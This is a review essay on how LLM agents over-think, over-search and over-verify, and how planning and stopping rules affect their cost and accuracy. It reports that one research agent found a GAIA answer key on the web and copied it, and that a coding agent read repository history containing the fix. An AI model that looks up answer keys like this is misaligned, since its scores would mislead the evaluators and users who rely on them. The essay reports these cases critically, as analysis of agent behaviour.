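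Bai and colleagues also found that models used more tokens on the 100 issues that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2, an open model from Moonshot. The researchers suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise an issue they can't solve.

Analysis paralysis can also take the form of repeatedly searching and reading files without editing or testing anything. Shu and colleagues, partly inspired by the concept of analysis paralysis, built a detector for "search loops", which they define as ten or more searches or file reads in a row with no edit or test between them. In 2,500 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, they found such loops in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. The loops were twice as common on hard issues as on easy ones, so difficulty may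 explain much of the gap. Cuadron and colleagues' judge would probably have given these loops a low overthinking score, since every file read is an interaction with the environment.

### More effort now brings more actions

Raising the effort level of newer agents can make them act more, which suggests that reasoning isn't taking the place of action. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 took 31.3 actions per task at the lowest effort level they tested and 54.4 at the highest. Much of the increase was exploring and reading code. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%.

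They conclude that the extra actions were not mostly unproductive, because the number of actions after the last edit or passing test did not grow. But this measure counts a passing test as productive even if the agent has already run it five times. They also did not examine the reasoning text, so their results do not show how much of the thinking between actions was useful.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, and which therefore didn't require the extra effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, raising GPT-5.6 Sol from low to extra-high effort increased its average cost on these tasks from $0.27 to $1.24 and nearly doubled the number of calls to the model, from 14.7 to 28.4. But with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna needed four times as many calls as at low effort and cost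 4.6 times as much.

As part of the extra work, all eight models planned and ran more checks at higher effort on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, whether they passed at both settings or failed at both. More checking did not always catch the mistake. In one task from another benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's own check rejected the output, while the low-effort run passed.

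Some of the apparent benefit of high effort also came from reading the project's history, which was available in the original SWE-Bench Pro environment and sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

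Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tested effort on 25 SWE-bench Verified issues that they selected because the known fixes were large:

| Effort | Opus 5: resolved | Opus 5: cost per resolved issue | Sonnet 5: resolved | Sonnet 5: cost per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | $0.75 | 12 | $1.76 |
| High | 18 | $1.89 | 19 | $2.32 |
| Extra high | 16 | $3.62 | 17 | $3.00 |

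Extra effort barely helped Opus 5, the stronger model. At high effort, Sonnet 5 resolved every issue it had resolved at low effort and seven more, which a rule that always kept it at low effort would have missed. Neither model did better above high effort, and every run that timed out was at one of the two levels above that. The exact counts deserve little weight because there were only 25 issues and results often changed when Weinberger and Hozez repeated a run.

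In a separate experiment on 24 smaller coding tasks, asking the agent to develop several approaches and implement the best one multiplied its reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4 on six open models. The agent typically worked out about three approaches in text, implemented one and discarded the rest. The number of tool calls almost didn't change. The success rate was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% without the request. This result comes closest to the behavior Cuadron and colleagues describe, in which an agent reasons instead of testing its code, though the tasks were so easy that a second approach had little room to help.

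Demands for certainty instead made agents recheck facts they had already established, and one model reran a passing test suite six times. Across the experiment, the runs with the most redundant checking cost about 18 times as much as the median run with none, but succeeded no more often.

### When to try again and when to leave the code alone

Sun and colleagues propose starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the result fails a correctness check, rather than finishing several attempts and choosing among them. Compared with always using the highest effort, this method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. However, four of the eight models cost more with the method on that benchmark. The comparison also favours the method, because it allows up to two attempts at each task and includes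 a reliable check of whether the first one worked.

Without that word, the decision is much harder. Weinberger and Hozez simulated a rule that raised the effort when an agent showed signs of difficulty. The rule raised it on about two thirds of their hard issues but did not improve the trade-off between cost and success. For Opus 5, it did worse than staying at low effort throughout.

Newer agents still neglect feedback, the problem Cuadron and colleagues described, but often because they rush to act. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 SWE-bench Verified issues whose correct fix was already in the code. The agents should have confirmed this and changed nothing, but they edited working code in 35% to 65% of cases, often without trying to reproduce the reported bug.

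Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort across four levels did not significantly change how often it correctly left the code alone, which rose from 61.5% to 65.8% of cases. Instructing it to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if the bug was gone, raised the share from 60.5% to 88.5%. But when the code contained a faulty fix that still needed work, the same instruction made the model more likely to leave the broken code unchanged, which it did in 94% of cases, up from 77%.

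## A research agent that kept checking an answer it had already found

Coding agents often neglect evidence they could get with a single command. Web research agents can make the opposite mistake and keep collecting evidence after they have the answer. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case from SR2AM, an agent they trained to regulate its own planning. They gave it a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, which asked for the French equivalent of the Gaulish name "Odobeccus". Its first search returned a snippet from a crossword site with the answer, "Sent du Bec", which means roughly "has bad breath".

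The agent noticed the snippet but suspected the phrase was only a crossword artefact, so it planned to confirm it in etymology databases or academic sources. It searched for the two names together and found nothing. It then tried to open a PDF that contained the clue and to download the file with Python, but both attempts failed. Further searches on Gaulish names kept returning the same snippet. After 73 messages it answered "Sent du bec", which was wrong because it lacked the hyphens in the expected answer, "Sent-du-Bec".

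SR2AM was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The version before reinforcement learning accepted the answer after one more search and finished in 13 messages. A version fine-tuned on plain reasoning, without explicit plans, finished in 11. Both were right in all three runs, while the fully trained agent failed all three.

It was reasonable for the agent to doubt an answer supported by a single crossword snippet and to search again. But after several failures, it had no rival answer and no promising place to look for one, so further checks were unlikely to change its answer. In the run that Deng and colleagues present, the extra work changed only the spelling of the answer. A more lenient grader would have accepted it, so the run is better evidence that extra checking wastes effort than that it makes answers worse.

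This example is also a single question, chosen as an illustration. Reinforcement learning raised SR2AM's accuracy from 66.6% to 72.8% on a sample of 330 questions from 11 benchmarks, each run three times. It is unclear why the same training made the agent worse at stopping on this question.

### Configurator, planner and actor

SR2AM divides the deliberation at each step among three components. A configurator decides whether to make a plan. If it does, a planner describes the current state, proposes an action, predicts the result, and may continue with further actions and predictions. An actor then does the detailed reasoning and chooses what to do: search the web, visit a page, run Python code or give the final answer. In symbols, the probability that the agent takes action a is

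p(a | s) = Σ p(a | s, c) · p(c | s, u) · p(u | s)

where s is what the agent currently believes about the task, u is the decision whether to plan, and c is the plan. The sum runs over all possible decisions and plans. From left to right, its factors describe the actor, the planner and the configurator.

One language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, produces all three components in the same stretch of reasoning and also predicts the results of actions. The configurator makes a new decision at every step, so SR2AM can change its way of working during a task, unlike A2FM, an agent that chooses one at the start.

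Deng and colleagues needed examples of such behaviour for fine-tuning, so they reconstructed them from another model's reasoning. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 answer questions with the same kinds of tools and kept only the trajectories that ended correctly. The same model then read each whole trajectory and inferred a plan for each step. They told it to leave the plan empty wherever the agent was following an earlier one, and not to reveal results that the agent had yet to see. On web questions, where search results are hard to predict, they limited the plans to two steps. They added the plans to the original thoughts and fine-tuned Qwen on 10,787 of the resulting examples.

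This procedure limits what the configurator can learn. An empty plan in the examples means that DeepSeek-V3.2 was continuing an existing plan, not that anyone had compared the results with and without a new plan and found that it added nothing. The configurator also does not directly control when the task ends. If it skips a plan, the actor may still run another search.

In one of the paper's examples, a multiple-choice physics question, SR2AM calculated an energy of about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which matched option C, and confirmed the order of magnitude with a different formula. It then skipped planning and searched the web to verify the answer anyway. The search did not help, so it made a new plan to repeat the calculation. The code failed because of a missing import, and the agent ran it again before answering C.

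### A reward with no term for length

During reinforcement learning, the reward for a trajectory depended on whether its answer was correct and whether its format was valid:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, valid format throughout | 1 |
| Correct answer, format errors | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, valid format throughout | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, format errors, but a final answer the software can extract | 0.1 |
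| Anything else | 0 |

The reward does not depend on length, so a correct answer after 73 messages earns as much as one after 11. Deng and colleagues also discarded trajectories that ran into a length limit, because training on them could make the model's format collapse. That may have kept training stable, but it removed the only penalty on very long runs. They also kept GRPO's division by length, which weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers.

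Deng and colleagues conclude that this training taught the model to plan further ahead rather than more often. The average planning horizon, the number of steps a plan covers, rose by 22.8%, and plans of two or more steps went from 5.3% of turns to 14.9%. Turns without a plan fell slightly, from 15.6% to 13.6%, so the fully trained agent still makes a plan on about six of every seven turns.

That is true per turn, but over-verification adds turns. An agent that plans on 86% of its turns makes many more plans in a 73-message run than in a 13-message one.

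### What the option to skip a plan is worth

To measure what each component contributed, Deng and colleagues removed them one at a time from the fine-tuning examples and trained the model again:

| Training | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning examples | 4,925 | 66.6% |
| Without the option to skip planning | 5,451 | 65.2% |
| With plans as unstructured text | 4,602 | 65.2% |
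| Without the limit on plans for web tasks | 4,829 | 65.3% |
| Without free-form reasoning | 1,188 | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's original reasoning, no added plans | 3,844 | 65.3% |
| Full examples, then reinforcement learning | 5,414 | 72.8% |

Letting the agent skip plans used about 10% fewer tokens than planning at every turn and did not reduce accuracy. However, plain imitation of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning used 22% fewer tokens than the full system. Planning at every turn added about 1,600 tokens to plain imitation, and the option to skip removed only about a third of them. The full system was more accurate than plain imitation by 1.3 percentage points, or about 13 of the 990 runs, which is too small a difference to show whether the plans were worth the extra tokens.

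The structure might still help later by giving reinforcement learning a better starting point. Deng and colleagues tested this on an earlier SR2AM with 8 billion parameters. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it averaged 56.2%, compared with 47.6% for the same base model trained without the structure, and used 34% fewer reasoning tokens. But SR2AM had first imitated trajectories from o4-mini, a stronger model, and the base model had not. When both kinds of fine-tuning examples came from o4-mini, training on the structured ones gave scores 1.2 to 3.5 points higher before any reinforcement learning. Reasoning also still grew with the structure in place, from about 2,100 tokens per trajectory to 3,600 during the small SR2AM's training.

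The 30-billion-parameter SR2AM looks economical next to other agents of its size. On the full benchmarks, it averaged 5,518 reasoning tokens per trajectory, less than half the 11,295 used by the research agent MiroThinker-v1.5-30B, and scored 71.3% to MiroThinker's 74.2%. About half of the gap in scores comes from one of the eleven benchmarks, BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are very hard to find on the web. SR2AM scored 22.5% on it and MiroThinker 38.6%. SR2AM is therefore much further behind on the tasks that demand the most searching than its average suggests, but the two agents differ in too many ways to attribute this to its shorter reasoning.

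The counts of reasoning tokens also leave out actions and tool outputs. They therefore understate the resources used by sixty messages of fruitless searching, because the agent also has to run the searches and read what they return.

### Why reinforcement learning did not teach it to stop

Deng and colleagues suggest that SR2AM learned when not to plan during fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning barely refined this. The nearly constant share of turns without a plan fits their account. It can explain why reinforcement learning failed to correct a habit, but not why the habit got worse, since the fine-tuned version had learned the same thing and stopped after 13 messages. The content of the plans is a likelier cause. Reinforcement learning made them longer and more likely to include a verification step, and nothing in the reward discouraged repeating that step.

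Experiments on another search agent support this. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use a search tool, rewarding only correct answers. By step 50, it was searching on nearly every question. The share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence kept rising, to about 50%. Meanwhile, the share of questions it could answer without any search grew from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

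The choice of training questions may have pushed SR2AM the same way. For subjects other than web research, Deng and colleagues kept only questions that the fine-tuned model had solved between one and six times in eight attempts, which removed the easiest ones. On the remaining questions, extra work was more likely to turn a failure into a success, so a habit of checking would often have earned more reward. This is an inference, since they did not train a version with the easy questions left in. Putting those questions back would probably not be enough, because the model learns nothing under GRPO from a question when every attempt at it earns the same reward.

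The inference is weaker for web questions, which Deng and colleagues filtered differently. They had a larger model answer each question 32 times from memory and kept the questions it seldom got right. This removes questions about well-known facts, but a question about an obscure fact that one search would reveal, such as the French name for Odobeccus, could easily pass.

SR2AM's standing instructions may also have contributed. They required the model to verify all information by searching or browsing before using it, but didn't specify how much verification was enough. If, as seems likely, the fine-tuned versions had the same instructions, the wording alone cannot explain why only the fully trained agent kept checking for so long. But reinforcement learning could have made the agent follow the instructions more persistently.

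### The crocodile count

Deng and colleagues contrast the Odobeccus failure with a case in which, as they present it, the same habit of checking helped. The task, from the assistant benchmark GAIA, was to find how many nonindigenous crocodiles were found in Florida from 2000 through 2020, according to a US Geological Survey database. All three versions of the agent found the same records for those years, six for Nile crocodiles and one for a Morelet's crocodile, and added them up to seven. The versions without reinforcement learning answered 7. The fully trained agent planned to check for other species and verify the years, kept searching, and answered 6, the expected answer.

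In their commentary, Deng and colleagues credit this to cross-checking against an authoritative source. The trajectory shows that the source was a web page displaying the GAIA dataset, including the recorded answer to this question. The agent copied that answer without finding a mistake in its count or a reason to leave out the Morelet's crocodile.

So the example is not evidence that extra checking improves research. Outside a benchmark, there would be no answer key to find, and the agent would have had no reason to change its count of seven. The training may also have been flawed. If answers to some of the training questions were online too, the reward would have strengthened the agent's habit of searching until it found one. It is not known whether this happened.

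An AIME 2024 competition problem about counting rectangles inside a regular 12-sided figure makes a better case for the longer plans. The fully trained agent planned to look for a published solution and, failing that, to count the rectangles by computer. It rejected a badly argued answer of 66, found a page that derived 315 in two ways, and finished in 11 messages. The fine-tuned version reached the same answer in 61 messages, after trying more than 25 times to open a website that blocked it. This success also relied on a published answer, but planning for failure saved effort. The fallback in the Odobeccus plans was only to look for more academic sources.

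### Searching after the evidence has stopped arriving

Several studies from 2026 show that the problem extends well beyond SR2AM. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define over-searching as continuing to search after a model has the correct outcome. Because a model can be right by luck at one moment and wrong at the next, they look for average cost rising while average accuracy does not. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini search more, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches.

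They also measured weighted token use per correct response. They added the tokens a model wrote, a quarter of the tokens it read and 500 for each search, then divided the total by the number of correct responses. Raising o4-mini's effort from low to high nearly tripled this figure, from 517 to 1,492, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 74.1% to 74.6%.

Half of the questions, such as how many eggs tigers lay, had no answer. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

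To see when an agent already has the answer, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, had a copy of the agent answer immediately at each step while the original continued undisturbed. In one example, the answer was available at step 8, but the agent didn't give it until step 23. They tested seven agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. Four came close to their final accuracy after several steps and then kept searching for little gain. Another usually stopped once it had the right answer, and two improved gradually throughout.

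An agent may also search for a long time because it has not found the evidence it needs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, compared six agents on the same benchmark, using human judgements of which documents contained the evidence. The agents found most of their evidence early. Successful runs ended soon afterwards, while unsuccessful runs continued much longer without finding the missing evidence. For five of the six agents, more than half of the errors came from runs that never retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question. Stopping those runs early would have saved money, but they needed better searches to succeed.

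The most accurate agent in the comparison, GLM 5.1, also searched the least. It answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Stronger agents wrote better queries, and accuracy closely followed how much of the evidence they found, so these results do not mean that searching less makes an agent more accurate.

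Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a cap of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy. An agent that scores 70% would lose roughly 5 to 10 points, though they present this as a small concession. The true loss could be larger, because the estimate assumes that an agent stopped early would give the same answer it reached when allowed to continue.

### Penalties and bonuses for searching

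To curb needless searches, Tang and colleagues penalized the agent for every search during training. Searches fell sharply, but accuracy dropped below that of the model trained without a penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. A uniform penalty applies equally to necessary and needless searches, so the model can avoid it by guessing.

Their method, SAAS, charges only for the excess. For each training question, the model makes several attempts with the search tool and several without it. If it can answer reliably without searching, every search is penalised. If it succeeds only with the tool, the penalty is

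−α · max(0, N − N_min)

where N is the number of searches in the attempt, N_min is the smallest number in any correct attempt at that question, and α sets the size of the penalty. If one attempt found an answer with two searches and another needed ten, the longer one would lose 8α. Only fully correct answers incur the penalty, and training switches it on only after accuracy has stopped improving.

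On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SAAS averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy. The most accurate competing method, HiPRAG, averaged 2.19 searches and 49.8%. Here too, the average hides a loss on harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts, SAAS scored 22.6% with 1.30 searches per question, while StepSearch, another competitor, scored 26.2% with 2.27. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SAAS had the best MuSiQue score of the methods tested.

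Other developers reward searching instead. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a limited bonus for search effort when the answer earns at least partial credit, because an agent may have to word a query in several ways before it finds the evidence. The two rewards have opposite effects, and either could suit an agent, depending on whether it starts out searching too much or too little.

### Deciding when the evidence is enough

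The alternative to retraining is to add a separate check for when the agent should stop. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) breaks a question into the claims that an answer would need. After each search, a small model checks whether the retrieved sentences support each claim, and the agent stops only when every claim has support.

They tried this on a simple search agent built on a 3-billion-parameter model, which used all eight of its allowed rounds on 78% to 88% of questions. With claims taken from the benchmarks' own annotations, HALT cut the number of rounds by 20% to 45%. Those annotations aren't available in real use. When a model generated the claims from the question alone, HALT cut rounds by 2% to 18%, and accuracy held up.

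A 7-billion-parameter version of the same agent had the reverse problem. It nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% to 79% of questions it stopped before the evidence covered every claim. Roh and Han's rule, which had shortened the other version's searches, made this one continue in those cases. On the affected questions from HotpotQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 16.2% to 32.3%, slightly better than the 31.1% it reached by always continuing to the limit.

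These results come from small models and a closed set of passages that always included the evidence. When Roh and Han had the small agent search all of Wikipedia instead, the rule stopped it on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, down from 67.6%. The rule would help little when an agent cannot find support for a claim, as happened with SR2AM's crossword answer.

Soudani and colleagues' controller, RAAC, also checks whether the search is still turning up anything new. It tracks how many of the question's criteria the agent has covered, what fraction of the latest documents are new to the agent, and how much the agent's queries vary. It then lets the agent continue, stops it, or suggests a substantially different query. On BrowseComp-Plus, RAAC cut Tongyi DeepResearch's searches from 77.8 to 33.6 per question and raised that agent's accuracy from 37.9% to 47.9%. AgentCPM-Report, an agent that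 had tended to stop too early, searched more under the controller and found more of the relevant documents.

Some of Tongyi's gain probably came from the new queries that the controller, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote for it, rather than from stopping. Two other agents already ran on that model, so they are a fairer test. They made about 30% fewer searches, and their accuracy rose by around 3.5 points. Without the novelty signal, the controller stopped much sooner, and GLM-4.7's accuracy fell to 26.9%, below the 32.0% it had reached with no controller.

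Stopping too soon may be as common as stopping too late. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study called SeekBench, in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) attributes many errors to agents that accept an early mistake because nothing makes them verify it. Stopping early is more dangerous when sources are misleading. *DRNOISE* (2026) notes that a refutation can protect an agent from a false claim only if the agent finds and uses it before answering.

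The value of a check, then, depends on whether it could overturn the answer. *FALCA* (2026) trains agents to look for evidence against their current candidate. In one of its examples, the agent had to identify an Indian sportsperson and settled on Joseph G Abraham, who fitted the clues about an award and a gold medal. A search for counterevidence showed that he was born after independence, not before it as the question required, and that he had won his medal in Guangzhou, which is not a capital city. The agent dropped him and found the right person, Tulsidas Balaram. The agent could use each clue in that question to rule out a candidate. The Odobeccus question had only one clue, the name itself, and the agent had used it in its first search.

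## A game-playing agent trained to plan only at some steps

SR2AM could skip planning, but its reward did not favour skipping, and it still planned at about six of every seven turns. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, September 2025, revised February 2026) made the timing of plans the main thing its agent had to learn. The agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game resembling Minecraft, in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Its score depends on how many of 22 achievements it unlocks. Most steps need no new planning. For example, once the agent has decided to fetch iron from the east, its next few moves are obvious until a zombie appears or food runs low.

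### The advantage of a new plan

At each step, the agent has a context c, made up of its latest observation, its recent history and any plan it has already written. Paglieri and colleagues define the planning advantage as

A(c) = E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)]

where V is the reward the agent can expect from that point on if it follows the given plan, and E averages over the new plans it might write. This is the gain term in Russell and Wefald's value of computation, applied to writing a plan. The advantage usually grows with time, because the old plan becomes less useful as the situation changes. A detailed plan, such as a particular sequence of moves, goes out of date sooner than a general one, such as looking for iron, but gives clearer guidance while it lasts.

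Against this advantage they set three costs:

C = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The token cost is proportional to the plan's length. Latency is the delay while the model writes, which matters for a robot but is zero in Crafter because the game waits for each move. The last term is the cost of instability, the harm an agent does itself by changing course too often:

C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. If the plans were perfect, Q would be 1 and frequent replanning would do no harm. The lower Q is, the more harm each extra plan does.

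The agent never calculates any of these quantities. During reinforcement learning, it receives the game's reward, from which the researchers can subtract a penalty for plan tokens. Instability lowers the reward only by making the agent play worse. The instability term also overlaps with the planning advantage, since a new plan that makes the agent abandon a good course of action already lowers V. The formulas are therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for calculation.

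### A choice made by the first tokens

The language model itself decides whether to plan, with no separate component for that decision. At every step, it is prompted to write a plan if it has none or if its plan is out of date, and otherwise just to act. If its output begins with a plan tag, the software stores the tagged text as the current plan and then carries out the action that follows. If the output contains only an action, the current plan stays unchanged.

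The first tokens the model generates thus determine whether it plans, and reinforcement learning can change this by making the opening tag more or less likely in a given situation. A new plan replaces the old one in the model's context. The context holds at most 16 past observations, so a plan can also preserve a goal that the agent formed earlier.

### Planning at fixed intervals

Before training anything, Paglieri and colleagues measured how planning frequency affected a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, by telling it when to plan. They ran 100 games for each setting:

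| Planning frequency | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps raised the agent's reward by 0.036 over never planning. That gain is modest, equal to less than one extra achievement per game out of the 22 available. Planning at every step lost most of it and used 69 times as many tokens as never planning. Paglieri and colleagues call the best range a "Goldilocks" frequency.

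To find out why constant planning hurt performance, Paglieri and colleagues built a second game in which the agent searches a network of points for a target and can see only the points nearby. The agent that planned at every step backtracked the most, and it reached the target less often than agents that planned at intervals. The agent that never planned also backtracked a lot. The researchers conclude that a model that replans constantly keeps switching plans, while one with no plan moves erratically.

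The counts fit this explanation but do not prove it. Dead ends make some backtracking necessary, and an agent may also backtrack because it got lost for some other reason. Comparing each plan with the one before it would test more directly whether the agent was changing its mind.

The best planning frequency also varied between models. In the network game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse the more it planned, and did best with no plan or roughly one at the start. Constant planning also hurt Gemini in Crafter, partly because the model confused the plan tag with tags it had learned to use for its own reasoning. Some of the apparent harm from planning was therefore a formatting problem, much like o1's trouble with text commands in the software tests.

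### When frequent replanning helps

*PilotRL* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B both to write plans and to carry them out. On BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in a simulated grid world, the agent did best when it updated its plan at every step. Updating the plan every five steps instead cut success by about 15% and made the runs longer.

The effect can be much larger outside language models. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller pushed a block towards a goal using a learned model of how the block would move. It succeeded on an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, but on only 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. Such a controller cannot correct for prediction errors between plans. It also does not change its goal arbitrarily when it replans, which may be why frequent replanning did not destabilise it.

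A fixed schedule cannot respond to events, but an agent can instead replan only when something goes wrong. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that agents had to answer by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. It compared agents that chose their tool calls one at a time with agents that wrote a complete plan at the start and revised it only after a call failed.

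Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, agents working step by step read 1.3 to 4.7 times as many tokens as agents that made a complete plan, and accuracy was usually similar. On the dataset KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini scored 90.1% with a complete plan, reading about 21,000 tokens per question, and 91.2% step by step, reading about 97,000. The accuracy gap was larger for Gemini-3-Flash on another dataset, GrailQA, where it scored 84.5% with complete plans and 69.1% step by step. It repeated an identical call on 29.3% of those questions when working step by step, compared with 1.9% when it had a plan.

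The saving sometimes came with lower scores. On questions that combined several HotpotQA problems, Qwen3-235B scored 51.7% with complete plans and 61.5% step by step. A failed call is easy to detect, but a search that returns a plausible wrong answer does not trigger a new plan. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and expect step-by-step planning to remain useful for exploration.

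An agent can also use surprise to decide when to replan. The agent in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) works with a partner and interrupts its plan only when the partner's behaviour contradicts its predictions. In one setting, it replanned an average of 2.0 times per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. Replanning every ten steps led to 43 replans and a reward of 1,490. Using a separate language model to judge whether to replan led to 119 replans and a reward of 1,480.

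### Asking the model to plan when necessary

The example of that language-model judge suggests why an instruction may not be enough. Paglieri and colleagues first told their agent to plan when necessary, leaving it to decide when that was. The models interpreted the instruction inconsistently and often fell into a fixed pattern.

*AdaptR1* (2026) measured a similar problem in a model that could skip its thinking between searches. The prompt told the model that it could skip, but the model needed reinforcement learning to do so often and well. On MuSiQue, it skipped thinking 13% of the time before this training and 51% afterwards with the same prompt, and its answers also improved.

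An instruction to plan when necessary does not specify when planning is necessary. That depends on how the game would go with and without a new plan, and a model that has played few games has little basis for judging this. Reinforcement learning provides some of the missing evidence by having the model play many games.

### Examples first, then practice

Paglieri and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. For supervised fine-tuning, they had the 70B model play 1,024 games of Crafter. In each game it planned at a fixed interval, drawn at random from 2 to 12 steps. They used 16 planning prompts, some for the next subgoal and others for a long-term strategy or a way to get missing information. In the finished training examples, they replaced these with the prompt that lets the model decide when to plan.

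The examples showed the 8B model how to write a plan and follow it for several steps, and that it could act without writing a new one. Because the plans came at random intervals, the examples did not show when a plan was worth making. Reinforcement learning then had to improve the timing, using the PPO algorithm and the reward from the game.

For comparison, they trained a non-planning twin on the same games with every plan deleted, and then gave it the same kind of reinforcement learning. They also tried reinforcement learning without any examples:

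| Training | Could plan? | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | No | 0.286 | 992 |
| Examples only | Yes | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | No | 0.298 | 878 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 0.387 | 1,714 |
| Reinforcement learning only | No | 0.274 | 505 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Yes | 0.210 | 10,819 |

The fully trained planner scored 0.089 higher than its matched counterpart, a difference of about two achievements per game. It also slightly outscored the 70B model at its best setting while using 85% fewer tokens.

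Nearly two thirds of the planner's lead existed before reinforcement learning. The planner and its twin had imitated the same actions, so the plans in the examples must have helped the planner, either by making the actions easier to learn or by guiding it during play. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a plan explains the actions that follow, which makes them easier to predict. Reinforcement learning then raised the planner's reward by 0.044 and the twin's by only 0.012. It also cut the planner's token use by 8%.

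In the first version of the paper, the lead faded. Both agents eventually levelled off at similar scores because neither was good at finding food and water or building a shelter. The size of the advantage may therefore depend on how long the agents have trained.

Without the examples, the model scored lower when it could plan (0.210) than when it could not (0.274), and it used about 21 times as many tokens. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that an 8B model is too weak to work out useful plans on its own. The result also shows that reinforcement learning does not reliably remove harmful plans, since this model would have scored higher by never planning but did not learn that during training.

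### The price of a better score

The trained 8B agent used its plans more efficiently than the 70B model, gaining more reward for each extra token. When the 70B model went from never planning to planning every four steps, it used 10,951 more tokens and gained 0.036 in reward, or about 3,040 tokens for each 0.01. The trained 8B agent used 836 more tokens than its twin and scored 0.089 higher, or about 94 tokens for each 0.01. The gap in computation is even larger, because each token from the 70B model takes several times as much computation.

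Better timing explains only part of this difference, and the experiment does not show how much. The 8B agent had trained on Crafter and the 70B model had not. The 8B agent's plans also became shorter during reinforcement learning, which saves tokens even if the timing stays the same. A fairer comparison would use another 8B agent with the same two stages of training but a fixed planning interval. Paglieri and colleagues compare their agent only with counterparts that never plan, so its lead shows that optional planning beats no planning, but not that choosing when to plan beats a good fixed schedule.

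GPT-5 mini's judgments of the plans from 100 games give some direct evidence about the timing. After reinforcement learning, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16%, and dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, up from 35%. It still did neither with about two plans in five. The median distance between plans grew from 12 steps to 14, while the average grew from 13 to 23, so most of the change came from a few long stretches without a new plan.

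In one game, the agent stopped what it was doing when its food ran low, planned to find some, ate, and then wrote a new plan for making better tools. In another, it correctly planned to make an iron pickaxe and collected the iron, but then tried to make the pickaxe without a furnace nearby. A new plan, or just a check that the old plan's conditions were met, would have helped.

The plans influenced the trained agent's actions. When people wrote plans for it, the agent followed them well enough to mine a diamond and complete the game after about 20 attempts. No agent had completed the game on its own. The version without reinforcement learning often ignored such plans, for example by fighting nearby monsters when the plan was to mine stone.

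### When a penalty removes planning altogether

Early on, Paglieri and colleagues penalized agents for planning too often, since plans use tokens, and also for very long responses and invalid actions. Many of the agents stopped planning entirely. The researchers then removed the penalties, and the agents gradually learned to plan less often and more briefly.

The revised paper tested a simpler penalty that subtracted 0.001 or 0.005 from the reward for each plan token. The agents again planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but this time their scores stayed about the same as without the penalty.

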